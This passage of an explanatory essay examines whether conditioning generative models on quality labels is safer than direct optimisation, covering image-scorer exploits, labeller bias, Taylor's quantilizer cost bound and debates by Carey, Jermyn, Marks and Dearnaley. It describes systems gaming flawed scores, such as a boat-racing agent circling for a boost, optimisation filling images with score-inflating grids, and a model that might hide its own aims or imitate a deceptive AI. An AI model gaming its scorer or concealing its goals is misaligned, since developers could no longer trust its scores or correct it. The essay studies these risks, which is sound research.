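Laxhar Lab also recommends telling the model to avoid "bad hands" and "mutated hands", so the popularity tags evidently don't reliably prevent them. Cagliostro Research Lab uses aesthetic tags, such as "very aesthetic", alongside its quality tags. The aesthetic tags come from a classifier trained on anime images. The later *animagine xl 4.0* still offers "masterpiece" and adds separate score tags for finer control.

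### Labels and direct optimisation of an image score

Image generators also allow a comparison between learning from a scorer's labels and optimising its score directly. In *IQA-Adapter*, Abud, Lavrushkin and colleagues scored about 3 million images with automatic scorers that predict how people would rate an image's technical quality or beauty. They then trained a small additional component for the image generator SDXL to learn what images with each score look like. To ask for high quality, they supplied a score at the 99th percentile of the training set.

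They compared this with a method that uses the scorer during generation. At each step, the program calculates which changes to the unfinished image would raise its score, and makes them. This method raised the chosen scorer's ratings, but generally not other scorers' ratings.

In the supplement to an earlier version, *IQA-Adapter* (2024), strong optimisation of this kind spread grid-like patterns across the image with some scorers. With another, it added objects that the scorer focused on, which inflated its rating. Other images filled up with fine detail and variations in colour.

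Conditioning on a high score largely avoided these patterns. It raised ratings by an average of 7–9% across many scorers, and the gain was not much larger on the scorer that supplied the labels. This is probably because the model can only associate a high score with features of highly scored training images. Grids that inflate a score are rare in ordinary pictures, so the model has little chance to learn them. Direct optimisation can still find them because it searches for whatever raises the score.

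This protection has limits. The researchers could strengthen the label's effect with guidance that exaggerates the difference between the model's high-score and low-score predictions. When they combined strong guidance with a high setting for the added component, the model sometimes produced over-stylised images. These usually looked no better, but most of the scorers rated them highly, apparently because the scorers shared a bias towards that style.

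High settings of the added component also brought out the preferences of individual scorers. One scorer's labels led to sharper images and another's to more saturated colours. When asked for low beauty scores, the model sometimes added watermarks, probably because many of the stock photographs in its training data had them. This bias towards a correlated feature is reasonable here, since a watermark spoils a picture.

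The scorers also often miss distorted limbs and physically impossible scenes, so aiming for a high score does little to prevent either. Most were developed to assess real photographs, where the usual faults are blur, noise and compression. Higher ratings also did not make the generator better at following instructions about the number, colour and position of objects. Only five of the 25 versions tested beat the original SDXL overall, the best of them by about half a percentage point. Some versions added small details that made the number of objects wrong.

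### Testing a model with its own labeller

Developers often measure the effect of a label with the scorer that assigned it, as in the toxicity experiments of Korbak and colleagues. This is convenient and shows whether the model learned the label, but it overstates the improvement in quality because selecting texts by score favours those the scorer overrates. If the model learns the features that caused the overrating, the scorer will overrate the model's output too.

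In the example of confident answers, tightening the label from the top 5% to the top 0.1% raises the minimum score from about 3.5 points to 5.8, but the share of correct answers falls from 62% to 4%. A developer who relied on the judge would see a large improvement even though the answers had become much less accurate.

A second scorer helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the image experiments, other scorers revealed the failure of direct optimisation, because it exploited flaws found mainly in the scorer it targeted. The same comparison would not have revealed the problem with the over-stylised images, because most of the scorers gave them high scores.

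Abud and colleagues therefore also ran a study with 1,017 participants, in which at least ten people compared each pair of images. The version conditioned on a high score won 60% of its comparisons with the original SDXL and lost 32%. This is good evidence that the label improved the pictures in ways people could see.

However, the study was not completely independent of the scorers' standard. Participants were told to consider clarity, contrast, brightness and colour saturation, all of which the scorers measure. They were also told to watch for extra fingers and distorted bodies, but they did not see the prompts, so they could not penalise an attractive picture that didn't match its prompt.

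### Correcting the labels before training

A defender of conditioning can reply that a flawed labeller is easier to correct than a flawed reward in reinforcement learning. The labels exist before training and don't change during it, so a developer can read examples from each grade, check whether the grades follow length, source or dialect, and change the labelling rule before using any compute to train the model. Cui and colleagues suggest that readable quality labels could also help people audit and curate training data in general.

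Developers already make such corrections. Cagliostro Research Lab revised the quality tags for Animagine XL 3.1 to account for posts' content ratings as well as their scores, aiming to balance the distribution of quality. Laxhar Lab adjusts for source and rating for a similar reason. An image can then rank highly by scoring well against comparable images, rather than by belonging to a popular category.

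An audit has to sample the top group directly, because a random sample of 1,000 documents from the whole corpus contains, on average, only one from the top 0.1%. In the example of confident answers, a sample of 100 from the top group would contain about 96 wrong answers, and anyone able to check them would notice at once. The developer could then lower the standard to the top third, or rank each answer only against others that sound equally confident.

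Audits are much less effective against errors the labeller was not able to detect. An auditor can find the flaw in a difficult proof only with more skill, time or better tools than the labeller had. An audit also covers only the labelled corpus, so it does not show what a model will do when guidance pushes it beyond the labelled examples, as happened with the over-stylised images.

Developers can avoid part of the problem when a task has a reliable automatic check. Confident comments do not affect whether a program passes its tests, and software can verify every step of a formal proof. Labels from such checks are largely free of bias towards style, and they can be more reliable than a person's judgment of work that is too long or complicated for anyone to follow.

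Even so, the label reflects only what the check measures. AlphaCode's developers had to add many more tests before most of the programs labelled correct were actually correct, and a program that passes every test may still be insecure or impossible to maintain. A proof checker establishes that a proof supports a formal statement, but a person still has to decide whether that statement expresses the intended theorem. Essays, advice and research plans have no comparable check, so their labels depend on somebody's judgement.

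## Whether conditioning replaces strong optimisation, and at what risk

When a system searches hard for a high score, it often finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, recalls a system that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling to hit the same speed boost instead of finishing the race. If quality labels could produce excellent work through ordinary sampling, developers might avoid this kind of search. The argument runs as follows:

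1. A pretrained model can already represent excellent outputs, so it gives them some probability.
2. Quality labels can identify such outputs in the training data.
3. Sampling under a label is mild, because the model produces a typical example of the labelled text instead of searching for the highest score.
4. Developers can therefore get excellent results without strong optimisation.

### Where the premises can fail

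The first premise fails if the probability is too small to use, as it can be for a proof that depends on many correct choices. No corpus is likely to contain enough comparable proofs to label. In the forum post *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Marks expects models conditioned on human work to reach the upper end of human ability but not to go much further or find new strategies.

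Developers can add better examples to the data, but they need a source for them. The robot model π0.7 learned some of its best behaviour from policies that reinforcement learning had already improved. In such cases, the strong optimisation happens before the labelling, and any exploit those policies learned may enter the data with a top label.

The second premise fails if the labeller makes more mistakes than there are excellent documents, or if it rewards a feature, such as confidence, that no longer correlates with quality at the top of the scale. Both problems get worse as the label gets stricter.

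The third premise depends on what "mild" means. Generation under a label takes one sample and no search. But if the model has learned the label exactly, sampling repeatedly without the label and keeping only the outputs that fit it would give the same distribution. For a label on two documents in a million, that would take about half a million draws per output kept, which few people would call mild. Mildness is better measured by how much the label changes the probabilities of outputs.

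The labelled texts may also be products of optimisation. To imitate a chess grandmaster, a model has to find moves about as good as the grandmaster's, and it may do so by searching internally. Marks imagines a model that approximates human behaviour by planning three steps ahead, but plans four steps ahead in an unfamiliar situation. He doubts that the extra step would make its behaviour very strange, but notes that this kind of training does not address the worry that a model could develop and hide its own aims.

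The premises also conflict when excellent outputs are very rare. If one output in 50 is excellent, a label on 4% of the data can make half of the labelled outputs excellent, and conditioning on it multiplies any output's probability by at most 25. If one in a million is excellent, the same result needs a label on at most two outputs in a million, and conditioning on that label can multiply some probabilities by 500,000. The argument is therefore most plausible for outputs that are uncommon but not extremely rare.

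### Quantilizers and the cost bound

Jessica Taylor studied a similar compromise between imitation and optimisation in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*. Her quantilizer starts with a base distribution D over actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks the actions by a utility function, keeps the top-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the probability, and draws one of these at random. It imitates D when q is 1, and as q approaches zero it approaches a maximiser that considers only actions in D.

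Every action that the quantilizer keeps becomes 1/q times as likely, except that an action on the borderline may increase by less. All other actions get a probability of zero. The quantilizer's probability Q(a) for any action a therefore satisfies:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now let c(a) be an action's hidden cost, meaning harm that the utility function leaves out, and suppose that no cost is negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives:

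expected cost under Q = Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ Σ D(a) × c(a) / q = (expected cost under D) / q

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the research institute where Taylor worked, gives two examples. Choosing from the top 10% of actions causes at most 10 times as much harm on average as choosing from the base distribution, and choosing from the top 1% causes at most 100 times as much.

A quantilizer can reach this limit. Suppose that one of 1,000 equally likely plans causes 1,000 units of hidden damage and the others cause none, so the average damage across plans is 1 unit. If the harmful plan ranks among the best ten, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses it a tenth of the time, and the expected damage is 100 units. A maximiser would choose it every time if it ranked first, causing 1,000 units. With a billion plans and the same average damage, a maximiser could cause a billion units.

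Taylor also proved that the quantilizer is optimal in the worst case if the designer knows only the average of the hidden costs under the base distribution. In that case, all the cost falls on the action whose probability a strategy has increased the most, so the designer should limit the largest increase. For any given limit, quantilizing achieves the most utility.

### What the guarantee assumes about hidden effects

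The proof requires non-negative costs because a quantilizer can lose hidden benefits as well as increase hidden harms. Suppose one plan in 1,000 has a hidden benefit of 1,000 units and another one in 1,000 has a hidden harm of 1,000 units, so the average hidden effect in the base distribution is zero. If only the harmful plan ranks in the top 1%, a quantilizer that samples from that 1% loses 100 units on average.

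Carey extends Taylor's guarantee to hidden benefits of at most b per action. If the base distribution's average hidden loss is at most k, the quantilizer's average hidden loss is at most:

k/q + b × (1 − q)/q

When k = b = 1 and q = 0.05, the limit is 39 instead of 20. If hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only pure imitation has a guarantee. If harms are limited but benefits are not, either imitation or maximisation has a better guarantee than a quantilizer.

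The condition matters for quality labels because ordinary text contains useful features that a labeller may miss. For example, a labeller that marks down hesitant answers may remove warnings that would have prevented harm.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games, each with a flawed score. In one, a simulated one-legged robot earned points for leaning forward, although the real aim was to travel and stay upright. The quantilizers imitated the human attempts that ranked highest on the flawed score, which is close to conditioning on a quality label. In all three games, they achieved the game's real aim better than reinforcement learning did.

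In the robot game, choosing from the top 1% worked substantially better than imitating all the human attempts, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. One of those was a pinball game, the only game where the theory gave a guarantee. The models learned from a limited number of human attempts, so they only approximated the quantilizers in the theorem. *Quantilization*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

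### The same bound for a quality label

A quality label obeys Taylor's bound with P(t) in place of q, because a label t makes no output x more than 1/P(t) times as likely:

π(x | t) ≤ π₀(x) / P(t)

Repeating the earlier calculation with a non-negative cost c(x) gives:

E[c | t] ≤ E[c] / P(t)

If a label covers 5% of documents, conditioning on it can raise expected harm to at most 20 times the base model's level. If the label marks exactly the best 5% by some score, the conditioned model is a quantilizer with q = 0.05. A noisy label covering the same share has the same bound but usually selects worse documents, so the user accepts the same worst case for a smaller benefit.

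The ceiling on lift is the same for good and bad outputs, so a label that can make excellent outputs 500,000 times as common could also make harmful ones 500,000 times as common. If one in a billion of the base model's outputs causes a catastrophe, the ceiling under that label is one in 2,000.

RLHF with a KL penalty of weight β can satisfy a similar bound. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal model multiplies no output's probability by more than exp(1/β). With a pass-or-fail reward, a 5% pass rate and a β of 0.1, the optimal model is almost the same as the base model conditioned on passing. In both methods, the protection comes from staying close to the base distribution, so conditioning is not inherently milder than reinforcement learning. A developer loses that protection by making the label very rare or the KL penalty very weak.

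### A conditioned model as a new base distribution

A developer might treat a model conditioned on high-quality text as a new, safer base distribution and select again from its outputs. Suppose the first label covers 5% of the original distribution, and a quantilizer then chooses from the top 1% of the conditioned model's outputs. For each output:

Q(x) ≤ π(x | t) / 0.01 ≤ π₀(x) / (0.05 × 0.01) = 2,000 × π₀(x)

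Taylor's guarantee still limits expected harm to 100 times that of the conditioned model, but the conditioned model's expected harm may already be 20 times the original model's. The combined system's expected harm can therefore reach 2,000 times the original's. If the original model caused serious harm once in a million outputs, the combined system could cause it once in 500.

This calculation still applies if the developer calls the conditioned model a base distribution. The developer needs separate evidence that the conditioned model is safe, and testing can provide some. If testers find no serious harm in 10,000 independent outputs, they can be about 95% confident that the rate is below three in 10,000. Selecting the top 1% of outputs could still raise a rate of three in 10,000 to 3%. To show that the rate after this second selection is below one in 10,000, testers would need about three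 million outputs from the conditioned model before that selection, all of them harmless.

The safety of the original distribution also needs evidence. Text from the web is not safe just because people wrote it, and a model trained on it without labels only approximates a trusted human author. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn suggests prompting a model to write as a good person describing how they would accomplish a task. He acknowledges that the model might instead write as someone who merely believes they are good. No one can write down a complete distribution of safe actions to compare with the model's.

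The bound offers little assurance if ordinary outputs are already dangerous. If one in 30 ordinary outputs causes a serious accident, conditioning on even a label that covers 5% of outputs could raise the rate to two in three. A commenter on Jermyn's post argued that problems of this kind, where the training distribution was never safe, matter more than the statistical effect of selection.

### When the bound no longer applies

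The formula assumes that the model has learned the labelled distribution exactly. Suppose a model imitates the labelled text perfectly, except that it gives 1% of its probability to harmful outputs that never occur there. Its prediction error rises by about 0.01 natural-log units per document, which would be easy to overlook. But no multiple of the harm in the original data accounts for these outputs, because their probability there was zero.

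The bound still holds relative to the same model's outputs when it draws labels at their natural frequencies, but it offers no protection if those outputs are already more dangerous than the training text.

Guidance weakens the bound on how much conditioning can raise a text's probability, even for a perfectly trained model. If a noisy judge passes 5% of ordinary texts, conditioning without guidance makes a rare text that always passes 20 times as likely, but a guidance strength of 2 can make it about 400 times as likely. The same increase applies if the text passes because it exploits the judge.

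Asking for a score above any in the data removes the bound, because P(t) is then zero in the training distribution and 1/P(t) has no finite value. The model still produces an output, but this depends only on how the model generalises.

When developers repeatedly train a model on its best outputs, the limit on expected harm multiplies with each round. Selecting the top 5% raises the limit 20-fold, so expected harm can be up to 400 times the original after two rounds and 3.2 million times after five. Each round looks equally mild compared with the one before it, so that comparison doesn't reveal the total increase.

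A similar multiplication can occur within one long task. If a system applies an independent 5% label at each of four steps, it can make some sequences of actions 160,000 times as likely, whereas a single 5% label for the whole sequence keeps the factor at 20. This matters for robots and software agents that receive a quality label for every short stretch of behaviour.

Many separate uses of a model can also cause harm together. Suppose 1,000 farmers ask a model what to plant, and 3% of its unlabelled answers recommend the same variety of wheat. About 30 farms plant it, so a disease that attacks it does little damage. If a quality label makes that recommendation 20 times as common, about 600 farms plant it, and the disease could ruin the region's harvest. A bound on the average harm from a single answer doesn't account for this, because the harm from each recommendation depends on how many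 other farmers receive the same one. MIRI reports that Taylor likewise found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

The bound also depends on how likely delegation is under the base distribution. A system that only aims for a good enough result could build a maximiser to do the work. Taylor's quantilizer would rarely do so if building one were very unusual under the base distribution. Recent text, however, contains many examples of people handing tasks to AI agents, so delegation may be ordinary behaviour for a model trained on it.

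### Whether power and danger rise together

Jermyn concludes that quantilizing offers little safety advantage over the model it starts from. Sampling once from a model of good people is about as safe and useful as asking a random good person. Stricter selection makes the outputs more useful but moves them further from the distribution that people trust.

He gives two reasons for the extra danger. Less probable actions have weaker guarantees, as the cost bound describes. The model may also imitate more capable authors, whose mistakes can do more damage. It might write as an outstanding biologist who invents a beneficial technology that also makes pandemics easier to engineer. With enough selection, it might even imitate a deceptive AI pretending to be such a biologist.

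The first reason gives only an upper bound on the increase in harm, so actual harm can rise more slowly than usefulness or even fall. Jermyn's second reason is an empirical claim about the text and its authors, so mathematics cannot settle it. For instance, a model asked for an elegant proof of a known theorem has few opportunities to cause harm, however skilled its imagined author is. The trade-off is more plausible for plans that affect the world.

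A reply below the post objected that quantilizers are meant to be safer than unrestricted maximisers when the base distribution is safe and the task needs little selection, and were never meant to be safer than imitation. This seems right and fits Carey's experiments, in which quantilizers beat the maximisers in all three games but imitation in only one. The condition that the task needs little selection also limits what quality labels can offer, because the most valuable tasks may need a lot.

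Another commenter pointed out that the guarantee needs a limit on hidden cost, and Jermyn doubted that a useful limit exists. Strictly, the guarantee only requires the average base cost to be finite. But if rare actions can do almost unlimited damage, nobody can estimate that average from a sample, so a bound of 20 times the average gives no useful assurance.

Taylor proposed a variant, targeted-impact quantilization, that might avoid part of the trade-off. As MIRI describes it, the designer requires low impact only within a specified domain. Jermyn wrote that he could not see where the improvement came from, because the resulting algorithm looked the same to him.

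### Three ways to use reward labels

Marks considers the case where every training example has a reward, which makes a quantilizer easy to build. He distinguishes three ways to condition on reward. A satisficer conditions on a fixed reward that the user would be happy with. A quantilizer conditions on a reward in a top percentile of those seen so far. The third upweights each output in proportion to exp(reward), which he regards as much closer to optimisation.

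An example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose ordinary outputs have scores spread evenly from 0 to 10, and one output in a million exploits the scorer and gets 30:

| Rule | Average score | Chance of the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 5.0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Ask for a score of 8 | 8.0 | 0 |
| Draw from the top 5% | 9.75 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Weight by exp(score) | Almost 30 | More than 99.9% |
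| Weight by exp(score/10) | 5.8 | About 1 in 86,000 |

The satisficer avoids the exploit because it targets a score that the exploit doesn't produce. This would fail if an exploit let the system set its own score, since the system could then set it to exactly 8. The quantilizer can choose the exploit, but the exploit's extreme score gives it no advantage over the other outputs in the top 5%.

The result of exponential weighting depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing the scores by ten makes the exploit rarer than under the quantilizer, but also removes most of the benefit. The quantilizer offers a better trade-off here, as Taylor's optimality result would suggest.

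Marks favours the quantilizer version, particularly for models that keep learning from their own attempts, where the target rises with the model's performance and the cost factors multiply. In a comment on Jermyn's post, he suggested asking for pretty good biology research and letting the model's standard of "pretty good" rise gradually, instead of immediately asking for the work of the world's best biologist on the best day of their life. Jermyn replied that this might avoid a sudden switch from imitating people to imitating a dangerous AI, but that the model could still get there gradually. Gradual change gives people more chances to notice a problem, though it does not lower the final bound.

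### Adding labels for harmful behaviour

Dearnaley (2025), in *The Best Way to Align an LLM*, is more optimistic about labels. He proposes pretraining a model on many clearly marked examples of good behaviour and then prompting it for that behaviour, so that the base model is already aligned. He builds on experiments by Korbak and colleagues and by Maini and colleagues, in which labels present throughout pretraining controlled bad text better than labels added late.

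This approach can change the trade-off that Jermyn describes, because it selects against harm directly instead of relying on a quality label to avoid it. Suppose a developer conditions on a quality label t and a harmlessness label g. If the labeller mistakenly gives g to a share m of all harm, weighted by its cost, then:

E[c | t, g] ≤ m × E[c] / P(t, g)

Here P(t, g) is the share of documents with both labels. The table assumes that nearly all high-quality documents are also labelled harmless, and that the labeller misses 2% of harm:

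| Share with the quality label | Highest cost with the quality label alone | Highest cost with both labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 times the base cost | 0.4 times |
| 0.1% | 1,000 times | 20 times |
| 0.0002% | 500,000 times | 10,000 times |

With a moderately selective quality label, the model can therefore be both more useful and safer than the original, even in the worst case. With a very rare label, however, the missed 2% is enough to allow a large increase in harm. The harm that a labeller misses is also likely to be subtle, which may be particularly common in sophisticated work.

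Another reason to expect labels to work better on a human corpus than on the outputs of a model in training is that people who wrote deceptive text in the past weren't trying to fool this particular classifier and can't adapt to it. In reinforcement learning, the model's outputs change in response to the scorer, so training can gradually find the cases that the scorer gets wrong. Labelling a fixed corpus avoids this problem, at least until developers add the model's own outputs to it.

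The evidence for Dearnaley's case is encouraging but narrow. With the full method of Maini and colleagues, harmful requests succeeded about a fifth as often, but the tags account for only part of that improvement, and the experiment did not compare the method with reinforcement learning. The experiment also tested only whether a model refuses requests from users. A refusal benchmark would not detect a model that responds to an innocent request with an excellent but dangerous plan.

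Better control also doesn't necessarily make a model more capable, since removing a small share of bad text hardly raises the chance of excellent outputs. Dearnaley's approach could make selecting for quality less dangerous, but for excellent outputs the developer would still need that selection or a stronger model.

### Whether excellence comes with care

Perhaps the best reply to these worries is that the worst case is unrealistic. People who do excellent work often check it, anticipate problems and consider other people. An excellent bridge design includes safety margins, and an excellent medical plan accounts for side effects. If careful work is more likely to earn the top label, conditioning on quality will also select for care.

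The formula shows exactly what this would require. Let h be the share of all harm, weighted by its cost, that comes from documents with the label. Then:

E[c | t] = E[c] × h / P(t)

The 1/P(t) bound assumes that h is 1, so that every bit of harm carries the quality label. Suppose 40 of 10,000 plans are equally harmful, a rate of 0.4%, and 500 plans have the label:

| Harmful plans with the label | Rate of harm given the label | Compared with the base rate |
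|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8% | 20 times |
| 2 | 0.4% | The same |
| 1 | 0.2% | Half |
| 0 | 0 | None |

If quality and harm are unrelated, about two harmful plans will have the label, and conditioning on it will not change the rate of harmful plans. If fewer harmful plans have the label, conditioning on it makes the model safer.

Marks gives a related reason for optimism, which is that human examples reflect values nobody wrote into the objective. If the people in the data never knock over vases, a model that imitates them is unlikely to do so, even if its reward ignores vases. This supports staying close to human behaviour, but the people with the highest scores aren't necessarily the most careful. Someone who rushes to get a high score may break more vases than average.

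Some evidence suggests that quality labels don't automatically select for care. Filters that chose web text for its resemblance to high-quality documents let most of the toxic content through, and image generators with popularity-based quality tags still need separate instructions to avoid deformed hands. These are weak tests, though, because neither the filters nor the tags were designed to identify careful work. Labels from experts who examined the reasoning behind each plan might select for care much more strongly.

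Even if skilled authors make fewer mistakes, their mistakes may be more serious. Suppose 0.1% of labelled plans cause harm, compared with 0.4% of unlabelled plans, but each harmful labelled plan does 100 times as much damage as a harmful unlabelled one. If 5% of plans carry the label, conditioning on it raises the average damage per plan about 11 times, from 0.0088 to 0.1, where 1 is the damage from a harmful unlabelled plan. The label would still appear to make the model safer in a study that counted only the number of harmful plans.

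Labels based on outcomes can also favour recklessness, because they partly reflect luck. The companies labelled most successful, for example, may include many whose founders took enormous risks. Being in the top third of a corpus could therefore correlate positively with care, while being in the top thousandth correlates negatively.

Researchers could have independent experts assess harm in documents of every quality grade, without seeing the grades. The experts would need to record both how serious each harm was and how often it occurred. Researchers could then generate outputs under each label, including the strictest one developers intend to use, and check whether expected harm falls as the requested quality rises.

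A controlled test could use the simple simulated environments that Marks proposes for related experiments. In one, an agent can finish its task faster by pushing a box into a corner from which it can't be recovered, which the human demonstrators avoid doing. Researchers could vary how strongly care correlates with high scores in the demonstrations, condition on higher and higher scores, and record when the agent starts to cause damage that the score doesn't measure. The data would need to include some reckless demonstrations with top scores, because otherwise it would contain no example of the failure.

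Such studies can be useful for fairly common harms. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting that a label cuts a harm from one in 10,000 outputs to one in 20,000, researchers would need about 470,000 outputs with the label and as many without it. Direct counting is impractical for a catastrophe that the base model causes once in a billion outputs, so developers would have to rely on indirect estimates of rare behaviour or limit how strongly they select.
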